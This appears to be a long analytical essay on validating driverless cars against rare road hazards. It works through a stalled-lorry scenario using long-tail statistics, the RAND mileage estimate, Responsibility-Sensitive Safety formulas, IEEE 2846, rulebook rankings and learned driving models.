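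These reports fit Squair's warning, but they are weak evidence for a heavy tail. At a constant rate per mile, five times as many cars will have about five times as many surprises, whether there are ten kinds of surprise or ten thousand. Some of the publicised failures also involve common situations. In a July 2026 letter quoted in Entrepreneur, a federal regulator said that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". If the regulator is right, failures at such scenes show that developers covered a common situation badly. Such a situation would still be an edge case by Koopman's definition, so an edge case in the news does not necessarily come from the tail.

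Others who accept that the tail is long draw different conclusions. Krzysztof Czarnecki, who heads a self-driving laboratory at the University of Waterloo, told AutoTrader that the technology is 99% there but needs "a whole bunch more nines". He expects no Level 5 car for at least a decade. He is still building a public dataset of oddities, such as a sofa tied loosely to a car roof, because he thinks developers can train their systems on them. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum essay, is more pessimistic about fixing problems one at a time. It argues that a car that needs a human to prevent an accident on one trip in a hundred has little of the value of a driverless one, because nobody knows beforehand which trip it will be and a person has to be ready on all of them.

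### Two fleets with the same number of surprises

An invented example shows why the number of kinds of surprise matters. Fleet A faces ten kinds, each occurring once in 100,000 miles. Fleet B faces 10,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles. Both fleets start with one surprise per 10,000 miles, so a regulator who looked only at that rate could not tell them apart.

Suppose that developers repair each kind perfectly the first time a car meets it. A kind that occurs on average once in m miles has a probability of e^(−n/m) of staying unseen for n miles. After a million miles, fleet A has almost certainly met all ten kinds. Fleet B has met about 100 kinds, and 99% of its kinds remain unseen. Its developers have made ten times as many repairs as fleet A's, but its cars still meet a surprise every 10,100 miles on average.

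Koopman's slides contain a more extreme version of the same comparison, with 100,000 imagined kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, developers would have seen only 1% of them, and the average distance between surprises would have risen from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Real roads probably resemble neither fleet, because some surprises are much rarer than others. Fleet C faces 2 kinds of surprise that each occur once in 100,000 miles, 20 that each occur once in a million, 200 once in 10 million, 2,000 once in 100 million and 20,000 once in a billion. Each group contributes a fifth of the surprises, and the total is again one per 10,000 miles.

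| Miles driven | Surprises left, fleet A | Surprises left, fleet B | Surprises left, fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Under 0.01% | 99% | 65% |
| 10 million | Practically none | 90% | 45% |
| 100 million | Practically none | 37% | 25% |
| 1 billion | Practically none | Under 0.01% | 7% |

Fleet B improves little at first, but a large company could eliminate its surprises within a billion miles of driving. Fleet C improves much sooner, but its progress then slows. Beyond the first million miles, each tenfold increase in driving removes only about a fifth of the original surprises. After a billion miles, its cars still meet a surprise about every 136,000 miles.

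All three fleets operate in an unchanging world. Koopman adds that the real world keeps changing, so new kinds of surprises can appear while developers are fixing the old ones.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

Developers can estimate the chance that the next emergency will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds they have seen exactly once by the total number of emergencies they have seen. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this method while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts.

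Suppose the developers of both fleets log surprises for a million miles before repairing anything. Each fleet logs about 100. Fleet A's log contains ten kinds, about ten times each, and almost certainly no kind that occurs only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be a new kind is therefore about zero (0/100). Fleet B's log contains about 99 kinds that occur once, so the estimate is 99/100, and the next surprise will in fact almost certainly be new. For fleet C the estimate would be about 65%. None of these calculations requires knowing how many kinds exist.

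The result depends heavily on how engineers sort surprises into kinds. If they count a stalled lorry in rain and a stalled lorry in fog separately, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a practical definition in which a failure counts as new if existing fixes would not deal with it. For a driverless car, this would mean replaying each surprise with the latest software and counting only those the car still handles badly.

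Developers may be tempted to keep checking the estimate and stop testing as soon as it looks good. Repeated checking makes ordinary Good-Turing confidence limits unreliable, because they assume a sample size fixed in advance. Li and colleagues also provide an upper limit on the chance of a new failure that remains valid whenever the developer stops.

A test of the procedure used about 5,000 recorded sessions of software agents writing code, with 538 identified categories of failure. With perfect labels, the procedure needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. A car would need a far lower limit than 10% per trip. The guarantee also requires test cases drawn from the conditions of actual use, or from conditions that differ in a known way, so a fleet that drives in sunny cities cannot use it to certify wet mountain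 roads.

Two of their mathematical results bear on Koopman's argument. If the possible outputs can be listed one by one, even in an infinite list, the chance of a new failure never rises as testing continues and eventually approaches zero, so "never" is too strong in an unchanging world. But nobody can say how much testing will be enough without looking at the data, because for any amount chosen in advance, the tail could be heavy enough to keep the chance of a new failure near 100%.

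Meeting a situation once may not be enough to prepare a car for it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the Good-Turing method to situations that a system has seen too few times to handle reliably. If developers thought a car needed twenty examples of a lorry on a blind bend, a car that had met only one would still have a blind spot by this measure.

### 275 million miles

The rule of three covers a different problem, in which an event has not happened at all. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large. A car that completes 1,000 randomly chosen versions of the lorry test without crashing could therefore still crash in up to about 0.3% of all possible versions.

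Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to whole fleets in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would have needed about 12.5 years. Similarly, for a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles, Koopman's slides recommended testing for three to ten times that distance. He noted that a billion miles was about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

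In 2016 this meant that no company could demonstrate safety by driving before it released its cars. The required distance is no longer so far out of reach. AutoTrader puts Waymo's total at about 57 million miles up to March 2025. BGR's *Waymo Still Thinks It Can Make Your Streets Safer* later reported a claim of 127 million miles without a human driver, or 46% of Kalra and Paddock's figure. Assuming 4,000 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover the remaining 148 million miles in about a year.

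Driving 275 million miles would not be enough to reproduce the test, however. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the cars, their software and the roads they use stay much the same throughout, and Waymo has changed all three as it has grown.

The great advantage of counting deaths per mile over listing dangers is that the count includes harm from dangers nobody has thought of. A low rate over enough miles would show that rare dangers had caused little harm in those conditions, whatever the frequency of each one. Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, which is good evidence about frequent dangers but weaker evidence about those that occur once in a billion miles.

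### Attempts to measure the tail

Companies hold the data that could show whether real driving resembles fleet A, B or C, and Waymo has published part of the answer. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of the company's logs for rare and difficult scenes, using written rules and an AI model that interprets images. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of all the driving.

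The 0.03% figure measures how much of the driving was unusual, and it is compatible with ten kinds of unusual situation or ten thousand. Xu and colleagues sorted the scenes into 11 broad groups, including construction, cyclists, debris and a catch-all for everything else. Readers therefore cannot count the kinds that occurred once, which a Good-Turing estimate requires. The search could also miss a strange scene that matched none of its criteria.

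In *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found heavy tails in recordings of human and automated driving. They predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and measured how far the actual acceleration departed from the prediction. The bell curve that many simulators use underestimated the frequency of departures of more than five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000, on average. A power law, in which frequency falls much more slowly as departures grow, came close to the observed frequency.

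This result is useful for simulating traffic, but it describes how sharply vehicles brake, accelerate or swerve. Braking suddenly for a lorry or for a deer could count as the same departure. The fitted tails also vary widely between datasets. In the far tail of the Waymo data, a departure ten times larger is about 22,000 times rarer. In Argoverse 2, another automated-driving dataset, it is only about 17 times rarer, although the curve fits that dataset less well.

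Neither study settles the shape of the tail that matters to Koopman. A company could come closer by publishing, after each 10 million miles, how many kinds of surprise its cars had met once, twice and more often, and how it defines a kind. Even then, the figures would provide little evidence about kinds that occur much less than once in the total distance driven.

### Whether rarity limits the harm

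Defenders of testing can accept that Koopman's long tail of rare dangers exists but deny that it matters. They can argue that a danger so rare that a fleet doesn't meet it in a billion miles cannot be hurting many people. The expected harm per mile is the sum, over all kinds of danger, of each kind's rate multiplied by its average harm. A Good-Turing estimate limits the combined rate of all the unseen kinds, so it should limit their harm as well.

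This works if most surprises cause about the same amount of harm, but not if a few are catastrophic. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in a billion miles, sending a coach off a mountain road and killing all fifty people aboard. That failure alone would add five deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A fleet would still have an 88% chance of driving 127 million miles without such a failure. The case is deliberately extreme, since few road crashes kill more than one or two people, but a rate limit cannot rule it out.

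Many cars can also fail at once. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, point out that surprises do not arrive independently across a fleet. All the cars run the same software, and a clock change, a flood, a wildfire, Halloween costumes or a coordinated computer attack can affect many of them in one night. The same fault might then occur a hundred times before developers have time to repair it.

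San Francisco had a mild version on 4 July 2026. More than 100,000 people went to the waterfront for fireworks, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to go home. Entrepreneur, citing the *New York Times*, reports that some people were stuck behind them for over three hours and that at least two cars drove over exploding fireworks. Dozens of stopped taxis in the same streets can hold up ambulances, even if each would only be a nuisance on its own, so adding up the harm that each car would cause alone misses this effect. Such a night is also poor statistical evidence, because developers learn about only one kind of surprise when a hundred cars fail for the same reason.

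### Human drivers face a tail too

Nobody gives a learner a complete list of emergencies. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year for fifty years on fleet B's roads would meet about sixty surprises in those 600,000 miles, nearly all of them new, and would cope with most of them. Koopman accepts this. He writes that people "muddle through" when they meet something new, partly because they understand the world well enough to extrapolate and partly because they notice that something feels wrong and slow down.

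An incomplete list does not by itself make a driver unsafe. This is a good answer to the claim that adequate driving requires a complete list, but it gives little support to developers who rely on a list. People cope with rare emergencies because they do not depend on having seen each one before, and a driverless car can do the same only if it has some comparable ability.

Driverless cars also fail in some rare situations that human drivers handle easily. Koopman's slides show a vision system that missed a person standing next to a light pole and a cyclist on a real road, both of whom an ordinary driver would see. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that reached a similar conclusion at the scale of a city. Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving, but they have also disrupted emergency services and had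 close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

### Fewer responses than situations

The most promising reply is to challenge Koopman's fifth premise, that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. Whether a car finds a lorry, a fallen tree, a rockslide or a cow past a blind bend, it should first stop. The car may therefore need far fewer kinds of behaviour than there are kinds of situation.

*nuReasoning* (2026), which presents a driving dataset, counts an unusual scene as worth collecting only if it clearly changes what the car does. Its list of about ten such changes includes braking, stopping, yielding, changing lanes, steering away, taking another route and waiting. A strange object on the pavement that calls for no response gets a low score, however rare it is.

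If the reply were right, the arithmetic would be very different. Suppose that fleet B's 10,000 kinds of surprise come from only ten missing responses, each of which would deal with 1,000 kinds. A car would then need each missing response once in 100,000 miles. Developers who added the missing response, and did not just fix the situation that exposed it, would put fleet B in the same position as fleet A and finish within a million miles. Koopman allowed for some of this in 2018, when he wrote that generalising from observed situations to whole classes of them "will help".

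The difficulty is choosing among the responses. A car that can both stop briefly and stay stopped still has to tell Koopman's fixed stop sign from the one in a worker's hand. He gives another example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and could have driven between them. Something seemed odd, so he slowed down, and then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see. Slowing down is about the simplest response a car can make, but it was hard to recognise that an apparently clear gap called for it.

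A missed detection is worse because it prevents any response. If a vision system fails to detect people in front of light poles and cyclists in front of dark vehicles, a perfect emergency stop will not help either group. Such failures could have thousands of separate causes, even if stopping were the right response to all of them.

Some emergencies also require a response that would normally be wrong. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control lorry approaching from behind. It argues from this case that correct driving is "a concept defined by its exceptions". Developers could add "run the red light" to the list of responses, but they would then have to specify when it applies, and the list of situations would grow again.

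Li and colleagues' definition of a new failure could be used to test the reply. Engineers would repair the car's response to one surprise, then count how many later surprises the repair also covered, including ones that looked quite different. If most later surprises still required new work, Koopman's fifth premise would hold. On the mountain road, one speed limit for blind bends would cover the lorry, the tree, the rocks and the cow, as long as the car detected each of them in time to stop.

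## The case for general driving rules instead of lists

Some engineers would like to specify as much driving as possible with general rules, such as a speed limit for blind bends. If a car always drives slowly enough to stop within the road visible ahead, and never relies on other road users doing the impossible, its developers don't have to list a stalled lorry as a separate case. They can work from a few rules and the physics of braking, and prove what the rules guarantee.

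In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye made the best-known attempt at general driving rules, a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They proposed it partly because they distrusted the alternatives. They put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving and expected the public to demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. They estimated that demonstrating the lower rate on the road would take about 30 billion miles, and a company would have to start again after changing a single line of its planning software. They also doubted lists of test scenarios, because developers can tune a car to pass the tests without making it safe in similar situations.

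RSS aims for a car that never causes a crash and can make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. It does not promise a car that never crashes, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the car beside it swerves into it. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way that others have not given, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

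### Safe distances and the proper response

For a car following another vehicle in the same lane, the RSS safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B

| Symbol | Meaning | Value as the car approaches the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| v | Speed of the car behind | To be found |
| w | Speed of the vehicle in front | 0 |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the car behind during the response time | 0 |
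| b | Weakest braking of the car behind after the response time | 3 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking of the vehicle in front | No effect, because the lorry is stationary |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

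For the stalled lorry, the formula is d = 0.5v + v²/6. With 60 m of road in view, the car can stop in time from speeds up to 17.5 m/s, or 63 km/h, assuming it holds a steady speed during the half-second response. If the car might still be accelerating at 2 m/s² when the lorry appears, the limit falls to about 60 km/h.

Two vehicles heading towards each other in one lane both have to stop, so the formula for oncoming traffic adds their distances:

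d = ρ(v + v′)/2 + v′²/2c + ρ(w + w′)/2 + w′²/2b

Here v is the speed of the vehicle on its correct side, and w is the speed of the vehicle on the wrong side. At the end of the response time, their speeds are v′ = v + aρ and w′ = w + aρ. The vehicle on its correct side then brakes at c or harder, and the other brakes at b or harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set b above c because they think the driver on the wrong side should brake harder, but on the wet mountain road neither vehicle can brake harder than 3 m/s².

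Suppose the lorry had broken down in the opposite lane, and an oncoming vehicle was passing it on the driverless car's side. If both vehicles travel at the same speed, each has 30 m to stop, so the highest safe speed is 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the other vehicle is doing 50 km/h, the driverless car can do only about 35 km/h. At 63 km/h the other vehicle needs the whole 60 m to stop, so above that no speed is low enough for the driverless car. The car therefore cannot work out a safe speed without assuming something about how fast oncoming drivers go.

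Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap between vehicles is below the safe distance and they are also too close sideways, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. An oncoming vehicle that keeps to its own lane therefore needs no response. When a car gets too close to the vehicle in front, the "proper response" allows it to do anything during the response time except accelerate harder than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not move off while the danger lasts.

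The proof that this works goes through a journey step by step. Each dangerous spell begins with a gap just long enough for the proper response, so it ends without a collision, and the next spell also begins from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that verifies proofs, to check the argument for motion along a lane. It also compiles its model into code and compares the code's behaviour in simulation with the proof.

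If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must also swerve or brake to avoid the crash, unless doing so would break its obligations to anyone else.

### What may be hiding round the bend

A car can respond only to what it has detected, so RSS has a separate rule for hidden road. The car must allow for a vehicle in every hidden position, moving at any speed, except where that would be "unreasonable". Without this exception, a car at a junction beside a tall building could never pull out, because a vehicle just out of sight might be going at any speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore set upper and lower limits on the assumed speed of hidden vehicles. These limits can vary with the place, the right of way and other conditions.

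On the mountain road, the speed at which the car may enter the bend depends on the lower limit. If the limit is zero, the car must allow for a stationary lorry and enter at no more than 63 km/h. If it is 40 km/h, the car may assume that anything round the bend is moving at least that fast and can brake no harder than the car itself. It could then enter at 74 km/h, and would hit the stalled lorry at about 40 km/h. RSS therefore covers the lorry without a list only if whoever sets the limit allows for vehicles breaking down on bends.

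The general view and RSS also differ in a queue of traffic. A car following a van cannot see what is in front of the van. To stop within the road it can see, the car would have to leave enough room to stop for a stationary vehicle there. At 30 m/s, with excellent brakes, that takes 45 m, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that motorway drivers often leave much less. They let the car assume that the van's driver has kept a safe distance from whatever is ahead. If the van took the bend at speed and swerved round the lorry at the last moment, the driverless car behind it could obey every rule and still crash. They concede that nobody would then be clearly responsible.

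They make a similar assumption about people on foot. The car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle will not jump out, but Nolte and colleagues, who analyse the same danger, would require the car to be able to respond. To meet that requirement, the car would have to pass the stalled lorry slowly enough to stop for a driver who steps out from behind the cab, rather than at an ordinary speed.

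### IEEE 2846

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the values in their formulas, because those values determine what every driver may assume about others. The engineering association IEEE took up the idea of shared assumptions in a standard, IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. The working group's full name, according to an IEEE project page, is "Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making", which resembles the title of the RSS paper.

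The standard defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in each of a set of scenarios, according to IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page. It does not require developers to use the RSS formulas, and a companion paper shows how several safety models can use these assumptions. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, or guarantee that a car is safe overall. A later document, IEEE 3321, gives guidance on choosing values for the assumptions.

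Jack Weast, who had chaired the group for more than two years, later left for a new position at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo took over (IEEE, 2022). IEEE (2026) lists eight voting companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia but not Mobileye. In May 2026 the group issued an amendment, IEEE 2846a, that covers additional scenarios and kinds of road user, and it planned a July workshop to choose new projects. Its work may therefore reach more roads, but a developer still has to ensure that the car perceives its surroundings correctly and justify the numbers.

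### Crossing a solid line

So far the rules have only stopped the car. Getting past the lorry is harder because the car has to cross a solid line. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) described nearly the same problem, in which a removal lorry is unloading in a lane with a continuous line on one side and a pavement on the other. A law-abiding car has to wait until the unloading is finished. A human driver would wait a reasonable time and then cross, and a police officer might well order it. The paper proposed software that could relax traffic rules in such circumstances.

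Britain's Highway Code already relaxes the rule when a driver is passing a stationary vehicle and the road is clear. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* notes that the exception also covers overtaking a bicycle, a horse or a road maintenance vehicle.

California's rules look much stricter. The state's law on double solid lines, reproduced in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21460*, lets drivers cross yellow ones to turn left at a junction or into or out of a driveway or private road, to make a lawful U-turn, or to follow signs for special lanes. These exceptions do not mention stopped vehicles. California DMV's *California Driver’s Handbook* tells drivers not to pass a vehicle in front if there is a single solid yellow line on their side and only one lane in their direction. An older edition, reprinted in City of Albany's *California Driver Handbook Traffic Lanes*, allows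 drivers to cross double lines when signs direct them to because their own side is blocked, but a lorry that has just broken down has no such signs. Another part of the code or a police officer might still permit drivers to cross the line to pass the lorry, but a programmer working only from these rules would make the car wait.

### Ranking the rules

Censi and colleagues designed their rulebooks, the scheme of scored and ranked rules that nuTonomy used, for such conflicts. Developers may rank two rules equally or leave them unranked relative to each other. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule, no matter how badly it violates the lower-ranked one.

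For the stalled lorry, a developer might rank four rules as shown below. The scores assume that 60 m of the other lane is in view, and that an oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h will respond in half a second and brake at 3 m/s².

| Rule, highest first | Wait | Crawl past at 7 km/h | Go round at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not hit a detected person or vehicle | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Leave room for both the car and an oncoming vehicle to stop | Kept | Kept: they need 41 m | Broken: they need 65 m |
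| Do not block the road | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| Do not cross a solid line | Kept | Broken | Broken |

The car passes slowly, because passing at 40 km/h breaks the second rule and waiting breaks the third. If the developer swaps the last two rules, the car waits. The British exception supports the original order, while the Californian text supports the swapped one. Censi and colleagues suggest that developers handle such differences by adding regional rules and priorities to a shared international rulebook.

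A small change in the assumptions also changes the result. If oncoming vehicles are travelling faster than about 62 km/h, even crawling past the lorry breaks the second rule, so the car stays behind it. If their drivers take 1.5 s to react, that threshold falls to 53 km/h. A manoeuvre that depends on an oncoming driver braking also hardly meets the condition in British law that the road be clear.

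Rulebooks are short compared with lists of scenarios. Censi and colleagues reported about 15 rules in nuTonomy's software for a limited area. They estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals". A rulebook is still a list, and adding to it can have side effects. They show that a new rule is certain to preserve the existing preferences between paths if it ranks below all the others. A rule about emergency vehicles would have to rank higher, where it could change how the car behaves in situations the developers had already settled.

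They also think engineers should not decide the important priorities alone. They regard the order of the groups of rules as open to debate, except that human safety comes first, and they want public discussion and regulation to settle the priorities that affect safety and liability.

### Perception, grip and blame

None of these rules helps if the car fails to detect the lorry or misjudges its position. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately, but if it is at the roadside, the car need not brake hard. The two positions may be only 5 m apart, so a measurement error of about 3% can determine whether the car brakes.

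To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent sensing systems, each able to detect any object. If each system missed something important once in about 30,000 hours, and the misses were independent, both would miss it together about once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system separately on recorded driving, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours would be enough. But the misses may not be independent. Spray on a wet bend can affect a camera and a lidar at the same moment, and multiplying the two rates then greatly understates the danger. Later researchers have tried to extend RSS to account for uncertain perception, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, cites one such version.

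Tyre grip causes a similar problem. If the car assumes it can brake at 3 m/s² and enters the bend at 63 km/h, but the road allows only 2 m/s², it will hit the lorry at about 36 km/h. If it always assumes 2 m/s², it must enter at 52 km/h, even on days when 63 km/h would have been safe. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) found this to be a general problem with applying RSS to real vehicles, because conditions vary so much that a car has difficulty being safe in all of them and still driving normally. Dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, each with its own values, helps only if the car can tell which set it is in.

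The assumed behaviour of other drivers matters just as much. At 63 km/h on the wet road, the formula gives a safe distance of 9 m behind a vehicle travelling at the same speed, provided that vehicle can brake no harder than the car itself. The distance rises to 29 m if the vehicle ahead might brake at 5 m/s², and to 60 m if it might stop dead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept the trade-off and say that extreme caution would prevent traffic from flowing normally.

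Recent researchers have tended to find the usual RSS distances too cautious for their purposes. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts traffic movements, infers braking limits and other values from how surrounding vehicles have been driving, partly to reduce excessive caution. This makes its predictions more realistic, but where everyone takes a bend too fast, it could also make dangerous driving look reasonable. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative. Its researchers consider that desirable for cars on the road but unhelpful for finding crashes that a car could only just avoid, so they used distances closer to the physical limits. Both projects adapt RSS for other purposes, and neither tested on the road whether cars that follow it crash less.

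*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that RSS can also assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle departs from its proper response and someone else benefits. For example, a van might come round the bend too fast while the driverless car is waiting behind the lorry. If the car moved closer to the lorry than the rules allow, to give the van a few more metres, the car would be at fault for any collision with the lorry.

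Censi and colleagues demonstrated a related problem in a test of nuTonomy's planner. They made the planner register two vehicles about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed. The second ranking, which the researchers regard as an expression of RSS, protects the company from blame but led to a harder impact.

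The car waiting on the mountain road raises the same question. Under RSS, drivers who come round the bend behind it are responsible for stopping. A driver who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 3 m/s² can stop within 60 m only if they are driving at 54 km/h or less. The table of four rules nevertheless lists waiting as collision-free because it covers only vehicles the car has detected.

### When caution blocks the road

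If developers make every rule absolute, the car may have no permitted action. It can be forbidden to cross the line, to reverse into traffic it cannot see, and to stand in the road, all at the same time. Censi and colleagues avoid this by never ruling out a path completely, so the planner can always choose the least bad one. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of the field, describes this as choosing the "lesser evil".

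But the least bad path may be to stay put. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* crosses a lane line to get round a vehicle it sees too late, but it also ranks the rules against crossing either kind of lane line above a rule against driving too slowly. If the car is going slowly enough to stop, it therefore stops instead of changing lanes. On the mountain road, a car with this ranking would be stuck behind the lorry because it had taken the bend at a safe speed.

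Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated the complaint about caution and required their model to be useful as well as safe, because an overly defensive car confuses other drivers and blocks traffic. Their formula for oncoming vehicles lets the car crawl past the lorry by assuming that an oncoming driver will brake. If an oncoming vehicle appears, the proper response is for both to stop, perhaps nose to nose beside the lorry. This avoids a crash but blocks two lanes until one of the vehicles reverses. Robohub's article on narrow roads suggests that cars sharing their positions could adjust their speeds to meet where there is room to pass.

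More recent work tries to make the ranking more flexible. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of tests for driving systems, allows priorities to change with circumstances. An ambulance on duty, for example, may rank progress above keeping to its side of the road. A developer could also let a car cross the solid line after waiting five minutes behind a lorry, but would then have to define a broken-down lorry and distinguish it from the last vehicle in a queue. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to outcomes the planner cannot predict with certainty, such as whether a vehicle is about to come round the bend.

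Developers can also use general rules to limit a separate planner that still chooses most manoeuvres. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a system in which the main planner drives while a monitor checks the RSS distances. If a gap becomes too small, the monitor switches to a simple controller that carries out the proper response, then switches back once there is a comfortable margin. RSS treats each vehicle as a black box, so the main planner could be a neural network that nobody can fully explain. With correct sensing and braking values, the monitor would make the car stop for the lorry whatever path the network proposed. The network would still have to work out whether the lorry was about to move off, or whether its driver was waving the car through.

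## The case for learned judgement

Human drivers can often cope with the first stalled lorry they encounter because they know what a breakdown is and can guess that the lorry won't move soon. Developers who favour learned judgement think a system with similarly broad knowledge could cope too.

In *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* (2026), Kannan, a vice-president at the driverless-car developer Motional, argues that it is impossible to devise a protocol for every edge case because "there are just far too many". Instead, he says, a driving model should work through a situation it has never encountered "just like a human driver would". In IT-Online's *Nvidia’s Alpamayo family accelerates reasoning-based autonomous vehicle development* (2026), Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, similarly promises cars that can "think through rare scenarios".

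Some of these developers train an end-to-end network. Others start with a language model, which has learned about the world from text and images that have little to do with driving, and train it to generate a path for the car and a written reason for choosing it.

### Specifying behaviour by example

Engineers specify a learned driver mainly through demonstrations. They train a network on camera footage paired with records of what a human driver did next, adjusting it to reduce the average difference between its path and the driver's.

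Because the target is an average, a rare case has little weight. NVIDIA trained the model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) on driving data from a collection of 80,000 hours. Ten 20-second encounters with a lorry past a blind bend would make up less than a millionth of those hours. Even if the network's errors in those encounters were a thousand times the usual size, correcting them would improve the average by less than 0.1%.

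Long waits also distort the training data. If a driver waits ten minutes behind the lorry and then pulls out, a recording at ten frames a second contains 6,000 frames of standing still and perhaps ten of deciding to go. A network that always predicted no movement would be right on 99.8% of them. Researchers use the term "copycat problem" for the tendency to continue whatever the car was just doing. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), the research lab KE:SAI's account of a driving model it published in full, names this as one of two key challenges in training such systems.

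Developers can give unusual scenes a larger share of the training. Motional and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) built the *nuReasoning* dataset from 20,000 rare events, about 105 hours of driving that Motional selected from 10,000 hours of recordings. But developers can only do this for events that their cars have recorded and that a person or software has recognised as unusual.

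Rewards are another way to specify behaviour. The network generates several paths for the same scene, a formula scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Alpamayo-R1*, the part of the formula that scores the path penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions and jerky motion. It has no term for solid lines, so the network has to learn the rule against crossing them mostly from drivers who follow it.

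Human ratings can supply some of what the formula leaves out. Xu and colleagues at Waymo asked trained raters to score possible five-second paths in 4,021 rare scenes. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters may deduct more when faults combine. On the mountain road, a rater who thought crossing the solid line illegal might give 8 to crossing and 9 to waiting, while one who applied the British exception might give 10 to crossing and 9 to waiting. These points set priorities, as the ranking in a rulebook does, but a developer who trains on them gives the network only the totals, without the reasons.

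### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images, generates text and outputs a path. The model would handle the stalled lorry roughly as follows.

1. Two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto, supply recent images. An encoder turns each image into a series of tokens, the units of data that a language model processes. The model also receives the car's recent motion.
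2. The language model generates a short explanation, such as "Stop, because a stationary lorry blocks the lane". It has learned to do this from 700,000 video segments, each labelled with a driving decision and its visible causes.
3. A smaller network starts with random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values, one for acceleration and one for the curve of the path. Together they describe the next 6.4 seconds.
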